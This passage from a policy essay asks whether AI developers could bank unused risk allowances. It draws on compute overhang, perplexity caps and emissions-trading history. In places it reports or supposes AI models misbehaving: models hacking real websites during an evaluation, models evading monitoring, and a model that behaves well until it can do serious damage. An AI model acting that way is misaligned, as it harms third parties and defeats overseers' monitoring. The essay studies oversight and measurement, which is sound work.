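On these numbers, skipping the intermediate models does little harm compared with skipping the safety research. But the lab in Gan's model accumulates knowledge at a smooth, predictable rate, whereas an incident like the one at Hugging Face shows a developer a problem it wasn't looking for. The model leaves out such surprises, so it probably understates what a developer loses by making one large jump.

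### Does saved computing power make the next jump worse?

A developer that stops training new models usually keeps buying chips. In Gan's scenario, a lab has four times as much computing power after a year's pause. It can repeat its original schedule, as the lab in the third path did, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Or it can keep using half and move faster than it would have without the pause. This build-up of computing power is known as a *compute overhang*. Under banking, a quiet year would add to both a developer's overhang and its banked risk allowance, giving it the means and the right to make a large jump.

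According to Gan, Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. The AI Futures Project compares computing power left unused under an international agreement to "dry tinder", because it could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The group thinks this matters less for a pause within one country, which couldn't last as long.

The argument that one large jump is safer rests on the difference between state and step hazard. Gan explains that Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner also draw this distinction in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). If the step hazard of an advance doesn't depend on speed, the only effect of moving faster is to reduce a lab's state hazard, so an overhang makes the world safer.

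Gan calculates the effect of a pause for a lab whose safety research achieves nothing, so that pausing can help only through faster progress afterwards. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard while the lab waits and removes 0.201 once it resumes, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. A later pause helps less because the model in service during it is more dangerous. A 12-month pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8, and raises it by 7.7 percentage points if it starts in month 15.

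All this assumes that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. To see why that matters, suppose it is k × vᵖ, where v is the speed of progress. An advance of ΔF takes ΔF/v months, so the step hazard of the whole advance is

k × vᵖ⁻¹ × ΔF.

If p is 1, speed doesn't change the step hazard of a given advance, and Gan's result holds. If p is 2, a lab that moves twice as fast incurs twice the step hazard for the same advance. After a year's pause, Gan's lab starts the range moving twice as fast as it would have without the pause, and ends it moving about 1.35 times as fast. With p at 2 and the step hazard at full speed unchanged, the pause adds about 0.29 of step hazard, which outweighs the saving and raises the chance of catastrophe to nearly 78%. The pause makes no difference to that chance when p is about 1.6.

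Nobody has measured p, but there is reason to think it is above 1, because a lab that moves twice as fast has half the time to test each advance and notice problems. Limiting speed, or how much computing power a lab may add to capability research after a quiet year, would guard against a high p. It would also lengthen the time spent at each capability level, which is a drawback if p is close to 1.

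When safety research works, an overhang can also raise the risk by letting the lab finish sooner, which leaves it less time to learn. The 12-month pause leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if the lab returns to its original pace. A nearly identical pause, starting at month 1.5, leaves a 20% chance if the lab goes back to using half its computing power on capability. A regulator that let developers save allowance during a pause would therefore have reason to care about how they resumed.

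Growing computing power also makes a pause agreed between countries harder to keep. In Gan's paper on agreements, a follower needs 12 months to match the leader's frozen models if it starts cheating when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

### Limiting the jump itself

In late 2026, two of the leading AI companies discussed limiting capability directly, which would cap the size of a jump without requiring an estimate of its risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, started the exchange in November with an essay that proposed comparing models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, its first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Mowshowitz (2026) notes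 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI published its own figures even though this showed competitors where it stood.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These would rise over time, and developers could pass each one only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) objects that limits that keep moving amount to no limits.

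Unlike an annual allowance, such a threshold gives a developer nothing to bank. A developer that stays below the threshold for three years doesn't earn the right to go further past it in the fourth. It still has to show that its safeguards are good enough. A threshold also works with a simpler scale than a limit on jumps does. To say that one jump is twice as large as another, a regulator needs a scale with equal units, which Lewis thinks doesn't exist. To apply a threshold, it only needs to rank models correctly.

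Perplexity may fail even at that. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea of shared measures but described three drawbacks (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

- Perplexity leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from feedback on tasks such as coding. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has lower loss (the quantity behind perplexity) than its o3, but it scores 137 on Anthropic's general index of capability and o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
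- Developers could game it. They could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost.
- It could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a higher risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

A limit that omits reinforcement learning can miss a large jump. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. A developer could have made that advance without using any of its room under the limit. Lorica also cites Kaplan's warning that labs could spend the time under a limit looking for better ways to train. They would then have an overhang of methods as well as chips, and the first model after the limit rose could be much stronger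 than the last one before it.

Members of the AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion two days before Kaplan. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development. They note that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that this model would predict ordinary text badly. Pachocki had already conceded several weaknesses, including that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and that nobody knows how low it can go.

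Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable models are once training is complete, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together, these measures are a better guide to danger, but they bring back some of the judgment that using a single number was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to decide how much ability to evade monitoring is too much, which is close to assessing risk.

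### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from comparing forecasts with results. Before a developer trains a new model, its assessors could record what they expect the model to be able to do and how often they expect it to misbehave, then test it after training. If their forecasts were too low by a larger proportion for large jumps than for small ones, a regulator should require more than one unit of allowance for each unit of estimated hazard in a large jump. If the forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low, regardless of the size of the jump, this argument against saving allowances for a large jump would fail.

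Researchers could also test how well safety knowledge carries over. They could apply the methods that caught misbehaviour in one model, without changing them, to models one and three generations later, and compare how much misbehaviour they miss in each. Gan considers the productivity of safety research and its transfer to stronger models the most important things to measure, because they determine whether a year of waiting makes the next step safer.

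The value of p is harder to find. Finding it would require comparing periods of fast and slow progress to see whether the fast ones have more serious incidents per unit of capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish some of the necessary data: how much of their research AI carries out, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The division of computing power would also show when a developer was building up an overhang. But incidents aren't catastrophes, and developers in a hurry may report fewer of them. The problem of scale also applies here, since "per unit of capability" means little without a measure that has equal units.

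## Can unused risk be measured well enough to be saved?

The number of sulphur dioxide allowances an American power station can bank depends on its measured emissions. Federal rules require large coal plants to keep monitors in their chimneys that record the concentration of the gas and the flow of exhaust at least every fifteen minutes. Multiplying the two gives the weight of gas emitted, and the plant must regularly check its monitors against a separate method. If it emits 9,000 tons and holds allowances for 10,000, it can bank 1,000, and an inspector who repeated the measurement would get nearly the same figure.

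No instrument measures the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so an assessor estimates it from test results, incidents and the developer's safeguards. If the assessor estimates that a developer incurred a 0.4% risk under a 1% ceiling, the developer banks 0.6%. Another assessor might have estimated the risk at 0.1% or 2%.

### What a quiet year proves

The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence for a low risk estimate, as Bayes' rule shows. Under this rule, the odds between two hypotheses after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second.

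Suppose an assessor thinks a developer's hazard for the year is equally likely to be 0.5%, which is under the 1% ceiling, or 2%, which is over it. The chance of a year without catastrophe is 99.5% in the first case and 98.0% in the second, a ratio of about 1.015. Such a year therefore raises the probability that the developer was under the ceiling from 50% to only 50.4%. Raising it to 95% would take nearly 200 such years in a row.

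A year without a catastrophe provides weaker evidence of low risk as the ceilings fall. In year 4 of the halving example, the ceiling is 0.125%. If the hazard was either 0.0625% or 0.25%, such a year would raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to only 50.05%.

Smaller incidents are more informative because they happen more often. If there were 100 serious but recoverable incidents for every catastrophe, an annual hazard of 0.5% would mean an average of one incident every two years, and a hazard of 2% would mean two a year. A year with no incidents would then raise the probability of the lower hazard from 50% to 82%. But the ratio of 100 to one is another judgment, and a model that behaved well until it could do serious damage would cause few incidents beforehand.

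### Why errors don't cancel

An estimate that is too high in one year may not make up for one that is too low in another, because developers respond differently to the two errors.

Suppose a developer wants to run one model for a year. The model's true hazard is 0.5%, and the ceiling is 1%. The assessor's estimate is equally likely to be three times too low or three times too high. If the estimate is too low, at 0.167%, the developer runs the model and banks 0.833%. The true saving is only 0.5%, so the developer's balance is 0.333 percentage points too high.

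If the estimate is too high, at 1.5%, running the model would exceed the 1% ceiling. A developer with no savings has to delay the model or dispute the estimate. If it delays for the whole year, it incurs no hazard and correctly banks the full 1%. So the high estimate doesn't offset the inflated balance that the low estimate produces.

The table shows the average error in the balance for four responses to the high estimate. Each average gives equal weight to the high and low estimates.

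| Response to the high estimate | Average error in the year's balance |
|---|---|
| Delay the model for the year | 0.167 points too high |
| Ask for one new, independent estimate, and run the model only if it is low | 0.25 points too high |
| Persuade the assessor to lower the estimate to exactly 1% | 0.083 points too low |
| Run the model and pay for the extra 0.5% from earlier savings | 0.333 points too low |

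The balance isn't always overstated, because a developer with large savings could choose the last response, and the regulator would then deduct too much. But a developer that could wait or ask again would lose a lot by doing so. The more often it can ask, the closer the average error gets to 0.333 points too high.

The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to say that their AIs aren't risky, and thinks it would be difficult to build an institution that could withstand that pressure. A company has reason to dispute a risk estimate only when it is high.

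### Correcting old entries

A regulator could correct the balance when better evidence arrives. If an assessor learned in year 3 that the year 1 hazard was 0.5% rather than 0.167%, the regulator would deduct 0.333 percentage points. The deduction would fully correct the error if the developer hadn't yet used its savings. If the developer had used them all, it would be overdrawn by 0.333 percentage points and in effect have borrowed without permission.

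Anthropic made a correction of this kind in 2026, though the rating it corrected was in words. It uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms that outside contractors use to give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs, so nobody reviewed the conversations at the time.

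Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), published while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August the company raised its rating for February to low. By then it had searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it said the discovery of the gap made other unknown gaps more likely.

With a risk account, this correction would have reduced Anthropic's allowance. If "very low" had meant 0.1% and "low" 0.4%, the company would have lost 0.3 percentage points for reporting its own mistake. Developers usually know more about their safeguards than anyone else, so a regulator that corrects old entries would give them a reason not to look for faults. The regulator could reduce this problem by deducting more when someone else finds the fault first.

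The regulator could also make developers wait before using what they save. An account for 2025 would have closed that December, about eight months before Anthropic published its correction, so a one-year wait would have been long enough in this case. But if savings also expired after two years, developers would have only one year to use them.

### How well assessors can judge AI risk today

Anthropic's risk ratings are among the most detailed that any AI company publishes, but they are in words, so a regulator can't subtract a rating like "very low" from a 1% allowance to work out how much is unused. The AI Futures Project notes that its own proposed risk cap would need numerical estimates, and that an existing outside risk assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, doesn't contain any either.

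Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the risk of misalignment, meaning AI models acting against their developers' intentions, into parts that could each be given a number. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, for each part, one would multiply the probability that a type of misalignment occurs by the harm expected if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. He accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the three factors. If each estimate were equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, independently of the others, the product would be wrong by a factor of 27 a quarter of the time and by a factor of three otherwise.

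The same report raised Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk from very low to low. The company said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had changed the rating to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic had asked an instance of its own model, Claude, to review the draft, and the instance reported that senior staff had argued on both sides. Under a risk account, the outcome of that argument would have changed how much unused risk Anthropic could save, even with the same models.

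In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

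The doubt about detection is the most damaging for banking. Suppose an assessor would say "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. If low and high risk were equally likely beforehand, a verdict of "low" would raise the probability that the risk is low from 50% to only 56%, and a regulator would be unwise to credit much allowance on that basis.

METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, while doubting how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research.

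Better access doesn't remove the disagreement. In November METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of automated research again, this time with extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. An outsider couldn't check a banked allowance based on such evidence.

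The tests are also becoming less informative. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register improvements in its models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice a problem. He writes that in one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

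### How far experts disagree

Experts who do give numbers differ by much more than a factor of three. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on short-term questions) gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. In 2023 the institute had a group of sceptics and a group of worried forecasters discuss the question for eight weeks. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe was still about 0.1%, and the worried group's was about 20%.

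If a regulator averaged estimates as far apart as these, the result would depend largely on how it weighted them. Suppose one assessor puts a developer's hazard for the year at 0.01% and another puts it at 1.5%. With equal weights, the average is about 0.75%, so under a 1% ceiling the developer saves 0.25%. If the lower estimate gets three quarters of the weight, the developer saves 0.62%, with no new evidence about its models.

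Nobody can yet say which group is right, because the event hasn't happened and most of the forecast period lies ahead. Both groups have a poor record on AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. This is a reason to be less confident that progress will be slow, but it doesn't show how dangerous the resulting models are.

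### Surpluses that cost nothing

A perfectly measured surplus can still be worth little if the original allowance was too generous. The best-known example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which gave industrial countries emission units for 2008 to 2012, in most cases as a percentage of their 1990 emissions. Russia and Ukraine received 100%, but their emissions had already fallen by roughly a third or more as their economies shrank after the Soviet Union broke up. They were bound to have units left over even if they did nothing to cut emissions.

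Critics called this surplus "hot air". By the end of 2012, countries had unused units for about 13 billion tons of emissions, nearly three times the European Union's annual total. Russia and Ukraine held around two thirds of these units.

The treaty let countries carry these units into the next period without limit. At a conference in Doha in December 2012, governments still allowed this, but a country could use its old units only if its emissions exceeded its new allocation, and it could buy old units from other countries only up to 2% of its first-period allocation. Several likely buyers, including the European Union and Japan, said they wouldn't buy any. Russia took no target for the second period, so it had no use for its surplus there.

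AI developers could build up hot air in the same way. Suppose a regulator introduced the AI Futures Project's example cap of 1% a month two years before models became very dangerous, and a company's true risk then was 0.05% a month. With banking, the company would save 22.8% over the two years, enough to cover a 20% chance of catastrophe later, without having given anything up. METR thinks the present risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough harm, which is a reason to expect such surpluses.

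The governments at Doha also tried to stop new hot air from forming. A country lost any part of its 2013 to 2020 allocation beyond what it would need if it kept emitting at its 2008 to 2010 average. An AI regulator could similarly lower a developer's ceiling to its average hazard over the past three years. But a developer that cut its hazard from 1% to 0.3% would then have its future ceiling cut to 0.3% as well. If it expected this, it would have a reason not to reduce its hazard. The regulator could avoid this problem once by using only hazard from before the announcement, as the governments at Doha largely did, but not every time it revised the ceilings.

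### Does banking need better estimates than a ceiling does?

Supporters of banking can reply that all these problems affect any numerical limit on risk. If assessors can't distinguish 0.17% from 0.5%, they can't be trusted to distinguish 0.8% from 1.2% either, and a regulator that doesn't believe their estimates shouldn't set a ceiling.

But a ceiling without banking only requires the assessor to judge correctly whether the hazard is above or below the limit. In the earlier example, the estimate of 0.167% was too low by a factor of three, but the decision to allow the model was still correct because the true hazard of 0.5% was below 1%. The mistake does no harm if the unused allowance lapses, but if the developer banks 0.833% and later uses all of it, it will have incurred 1.333% against an allowance of 1%, even if every later estimate is perfect.

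This extra demand is small for a very safe developer. If the true hazard were 0.05% and the estimate were three times too low, the developer would bank 0.983% instead of the correct 0.95%, an error one-tenth the size of the previous one. Banking needs more precision mainly when developers use a substantial part of their allowance.

Errors in the same direction add up, though. In the halving example, a developer that appears to use half its allowance appears to have saved 0.875% after three years. If every estimate was a third of the true value, its true hazard was 2.625%, which exceeded the combined ceiling of 1.75% by 0.875 percentage points. Under free banking, it may still incur an estimated 1% in year 4, which is really 3%. If unused allowances lapse, it may incur only an estimated 0.125%, which is really 0.375%.

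So the reply is only partly right. Bad estimates undermine both systems, but under banking, underestimating one year's risk also allows more risk in a later year.

A regulator could make up for this by using a central estimate to decide whether a developer has met its ceiling, and a more cautious one to decide how much it can save. The sulphur dioxide rules are similarly cautious. When a monitor breaks down for long, the plant must fill the gap with high readings, and if a monitor consistently reads too low, the plant must adjust its figures upwards.

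In the AI example, the regulator could multiply the estimate by three before calculating the saving. The low estimate of 0.167% would then give the correct saving of 0.5%. But a developer with an estimate of a third of a percent or more would save nothing, even if that estimate was accurate. The developer would have a reason to pay for better assessments, and much less reason to stay only slightly below its ceiling.

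### Testing the assessors

The simplest test would be to have two teams assess the same developer without seeing each other's work. If their estimates were usually within a fifth of each other, their disagreement would introduce an error of around 0.1 percentage points for a developer with an estimated risk of 0.5%. If their estimates differed tenfold, there would be little point in banking more than a token amount.

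Two teams could still agree because they had missed the same thing. A regulator could test for this by having a safeguard secretly disabled in a controlled setting, or having researchers train a model to misbehave, and checking whether the assessors noticed. If such tests showed that assessors rated high risk as "low" only 10% of the time, compared with 70% in the earlier example, a "low" rating would raise the probability of low risk from 50% to 90%. The tests would have to resemble real failures, and passing them wouldn't prove that assessors could detect a model that was better at hiding its behaviour.

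A regulator could also run a trial for several years in which developers recorded savings but couldn't use them. Assessors would revisit each entry as new evidence came in. If they revised their risk estimates upwards about as often and as far as downwards, the case for banking would be stronger. If most revisions went upwards, the regulator could use the trial to estimate roughly how much to deduct from new savings. Both changes Anthropic made in August were upwards, but two changes at one company are too few to establish a pattern.

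## Do holders spread out saved allowances or spend them at once?

Opponents of banking worry most that a developer will save allowances for years and then use them all at once. Power companies, oil refiners and carmakers have all been able to save allowances under American or European rules. They mostly used their savings gradually, though some of their reasons wouldn't apply to an AI developer.

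### The sulphur dioxide bank

The US Acid Rain Program began in 1995 and gave power plants one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they could emit. Firms could save allowances without limit but couldn't borrow. In 2000 the programme expanded to many more plants, and each plant received less than half as many allowances per unit of fuel as the first group had.

Firms prepared for this by saving allowances. In the first five years, they used 26.4 million of the 38.1 million they received and banked the other 11.65 million, according to Ellerman and Montero's *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*. The firms cut their emissions by about twice as much as the cap required. Early forecasts of the bank's size had ranged from 2 million to 10 million allowances, though one consulting firm predicted 15 million.

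The table uses figures from EPA's *Acid Rain and Related Programs* (2015). Each year's bank is the number of allowances available that year minus the year's emissions.

| Year | New allowances (millions) | Emissions (million tons) | Bank at year's end (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 1999 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| 2000 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| 2001 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| 2003 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
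| 2005 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| 2007 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| 2009 | 9.5 | 5.7 | 12.3 |

Under the tighter cap, firms drew the bank down by about 5.5 million allowances in six years. Their emissions never exceeded the year's new allowances by more than about 12%.

Firms could have used many more of their banked allowances in 2000. Ellerman and Montero estimate that without the programme these plants would have emitted 15.8 million tons in 1995, with emissions growing by about 2% a year. That gives roughly 17.4 million tons in 2000, which would have used up 7.4 million banked allowances in one year. Firms used about 1.2 million. The realistic maximum was lower, because a plant that had already paid for a scrubber (equipment that removes sulphur from exhaust) had little to gain by switching it off, but firms still saved many allowances they could have used.

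Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, explained why holders would spread out their saved allowances. Each further ton of emissions costs more to cut than the last, so firms in Schennach's model save allowances before the cap tightens and then use them gradually until they run out. Emissions fall smoothly to the new cap, while the allowance price rises at the rate of interest, as in Rubin's model.

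### Did firms save the right amount?

Ellerman and Montero compared what firms did with a simulation of the cheapest possible path. They assumed that the cost of cutting one more ton rose in a straight line, that emissions without the programme would grow by 0.65% a year, and that firms discounted future costs at 4% after inflation. The simulated bank closely matched the real one up to 1999, and they concluded that the saving was "reasonably efficient".

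This surprised them, because they had shared the common view that firms saved too much. They trace that view to two mistakes.

The right discount rate for saved allowances was close to the 3% to 4% paid on safe government debt, which is lower than observers had assumed. Ellerman and Montero compared monthly returns on allowances with the stock market from 1994 to 2001 and found no relationship, so holding allowances added no risk that an investor couldn't diversify away. Most power companies probably judged allowances by the higher return they wanted on a new power plant. Measured against a 3% rate, firms saved slightly too little.

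Much of the reduction in emissions came from switching to coal with less sulphur, which firms could adjust quickly. This contradicts another view among observers, that firms had spent too much on cuts before 1995 and couldn't reverse them when allowances turned out to be cheap. The simulation also shows that such a surprise mostly changes the price of allowances, not the number saved. If uncontrolled emissions start 20% higher or lower than expected, the first-year price ranges from $54 to $162, but firms still bank about 2.1 million allowances.

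The test is fairly easy to pass, since several combinations of growth and discount rates fit the same path, and it covers only the first two years of the drawdown. Ellerman and Montero put the number of saved allowances used in those years at 2.8 million, while EPA's later figures give 2.4 million. Ellerman and Montero also studied the total for all firms, and accept that some firms may have hoarded or dumped allowances without changing that total much.

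### What happened when the savings came under threat

After 2005 the bank stopped shrinking because firms expected an even tighter cap. In late 2003 EPA had proposed a new rule that would let power plants in the eastern states use their saved allowances starting in 2010, so firms installed scrubbers and began saving allowances again.

Then a court struck the rule down in July 2008, but in December it let the rule stand until EPA wrote a replacement. In 2009 the price of an allowance fell from $187 to $61, according to EPA's *Acid Rain and Related Programs* (2010). The replacement rule didn't accept the old allowances, and by 2011 they were selling for $2, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *The End of the Acid Rain Program*. The 12.3 million allowances in the bank at the end of 2009 were worth about $750 million at that December's price and about $25 million at $2. Schmalensee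 and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, blame the collapse on court decisions and the new regulations that followed them.

Firms didn't rush to use their saved allowances while they were still worth something. Emissions fell in 2008 and again, by 25%, in 2009. EPA estimates that lower demand for electricity explains about 30% of the 2009 drop, and new scrubbers and cleaner fuel explain most of the rest. Firms had already paid for the scrubbers, so using the allowances would have gained them little. By contrast, an AI developer that feared losing its saved allowances could use them for something it badly wanted, such as releasing a new model early.

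### Lead in petrol

American oil refiners had a much shorter time to use their saved allowances. The EPA cut the limit on lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5 in July 1985, and to 0.1 in January 1986. A refiner that added less lead than the limit could bank the difference and use it until the end of 1987.

Suppose a refiner made 100 million gallons of gasoline in early 1985 with 0.6 grams of lead in each, half a gram below the limit. It would save 50 million grams, enough to put 0.5 grams in each of 125 million gallons in 1986 instead of the 0.1 otherwise allowed.

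Liski and Montero (2008) note in *Market Power in an Exhaustible Resource Market* that refiners made extensive use of this provision. But the refiners had to use their savings within about two years of the final cut, so their behaviour doesn't show how long they would have made the savings last without a deadline.

### Europe's two surpluses

The European Union's carbon market has had a large surplus twice, once when firms couldn't carry it forward and once when they could.

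In the trial phase of the EU carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, governments had no reliable data on emissions. The European Commission explains that they based the caps on estimates and issued too many allowances. Firms couldn't carry unused allowances into the next phase because, according to the environmental group EDF, nobody could tell what counted as a real cut without past data. This is the same problem as the "hot air" under the Kyoto Protocol.

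When firms learned in spring 2006 how large the surplus was, the price fell from €30 a ton to €10, and by 2007 it was below 20 cents, according to the French research institute Ifri. Dubois and colleagues report yearly prices of €0.70 per allowance in 2007 and €20 in 2008. A firm that could cut a ton of emissions for €1 in December 2007 therefore had good reason to wait until January. AI developers would have the same incentive to delay if their unused allowances lapsed.

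From 2008, firms in the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) could save unused allowances without limit. The financial crisis then cut emissions far below the cap, and firms still had 1.75 billion unused allowances when the trading phase ended in 2012. The saved total peaked at almost 2.1 billion in 2013, and the price fell to €4.30 that year. *The Economics of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* explains that the price stayed above zero because firms expected the cap to bind eventually.

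Zaklan, Valero and Ellerman show in *An Analysis of Allowance Banking in the EU ETS* that a steadily falling cap alone might have led firms to build up about as large a surplus as the one many people took as proof that the market was broken. In their main scenario, with a discount rate of 4%, the bank reaches almost 2 billion allowances around 2020, and firms use it up only in the early 2040s.

Nobody will find out whether they would have taken that long, because the EU decided to absorb the surplus. Since 2019 its Market Stability Reserve has worked by a fixed rule, which the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out:

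- If firms hold more than 1,096 million allowances, the reserve takes in 24% of that number over the following year by holding back new allowances from auction.
- If they hold between 833 million and 1,096 million, it takes in the amount above 833 million.
- If they hold less than 400 million, it releases 100 million for auction.

Firms held 1,023 million allowances at the end of 2025, so the reserve will take in 190 million. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any allowances the reserve holds above 400 million, more than 3 billion so far. In the model of Dubois and colleagues, the reserve slows saving and brings emissions down sooner at no extra cost to the economy.

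The reserve reduces the total without ever taking an allowance out of a firm's account, so it keeps the promise to savers. An AI regulator could copy it by issuing less new allowance to developers with large balances, but this would achieve little under a steep schedule. In year 4 of the halving example, a careful developer has saved 0.875%. At the reserve's 24% rate, the regulator would have to withhold 0.21%, which is more than the year's entire new allowance of 0.125%. Even if it withheld all 0.125%, the developer could still use its savings to incur seven times the ceiling.

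European savers have also had to keep up with many rule changes. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances, and in July it proposed to cut the 24% to 12% (Xinhua, *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden*, 2026). In October, negotiators for the governments and the Parliament agreed to keep cancelling allowances, but only those above 700 million (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026).

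### California's market without a bank

The RECLAIM market in the Los Angeles area shows what can go wrong when firms can't save. Starting in 1994, it capped nitrogen oxides from power plants, refineries and factories. Each credit was valid for one year. The local air regulator started the credit year in January for half the firms and in July for the other half, but a firm couldn't otherwise carry credits forward. The worry, as in the north-eastern nitrogen oxide market, was that firms would use many saved credits during one smoggy season.

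For the first few years, firms had more credits than they needed. The surplus expired, credits stayed cheap, and many power plants put off installing pollution controls. Then in 2000 California ran short of electricity, and old gas-fired plants around Los Angeles had to run far more than planned. The average price of a credit rose from about $4,300 a ton in 1999 to about $45,000 in 2000, and emissions exceeded the cap. In May 2001 the regulator took the large power plants out of the market, ordered them to install controls, and charged them $15,000 for each ton they couldn't cover with credits.

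Banking allowances would have given firms a reason to install controls earlier and savings to use in the crisis. This is the strongest practical argument against letting unused AI allowance lapse, because a regulator with no other source of flexibility may have to suspend its cap in the year when the cap matters most.

Firms with saved credits would surely have spent a large share of them in 2000, since they all needed credits at the same time and for the same reason. Firms that spend their savings gradually in ordinary years can still spend them quickly in a bad one. If several AI developers found the same flaw in their safety methods in the same year, they might all draw on their saved allowances at once.

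### Fuel-economy credits

American fuel-economy rules let carmakers save credits for up to five model years (three under the older rules), after which they expire. Carmakers can also use credits to cover an earlier shortfall. A carmaker earns one credit per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which its fleet beats the standard, so selling a million cars that average 41 miles per gallon against a standard of 40 earns it 10 million credits.

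Before a 2007 law let manufacturers sell credits to one another, companies such as Toyota and Honda beat the standard year after year and had no use for many of their credits, which expired. The industry made more use of saved credits under the separate greenhouse-gas standards that EPA ran for the same vehicles. Manufacturers as a group built up credits in model years 2012 to 2015, then drew on them over several years starting in 2016, as the standards became harder to meet. A carmaker redesigns each model only every few years, so its fleet average can't change quickly in either direction.

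In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the fuel-economy standard to zero, and the government applied this to model years from 2022 on. The penalty had been $17 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon, so the 10 million credits in the example could have saved a manufacturer $170 million. In December 2025 the Department of Transportation also proposed lowering the 2031 target from about 50 miles per gallon to about 34.5 and ending credit sales between manufacturers from model year 2028. Federal law still requires fuel-economy standards, but as of December 2026 manufacturers pay nothing for missing them, so a saved credit has little value whatever the standard is.

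Companies that had beaten the standard therefore lost most of what they had saved, as power companies did with sulphur dioxide.

### When it pays to spread risk and when it pays to save up

Firms in all of these markets had diminishing returns. The first ton a power plant was allowed to emit saved it from a very expensive cut, and later tons saved it from cheaper ones. Whether an AI developer would spread out its saved allowances in the same way depends on what it gains from taking more risk in one year.

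Suppose a developer has 1 unit of allowance to use over four years, and the value it gets in any year is the square root of the risk it takes that year. Using 0.25 each year gives it 0.5 four times, or 2 in total, while using everything in one year gives it 1, so it will spread the risk out even if no rule requires it.

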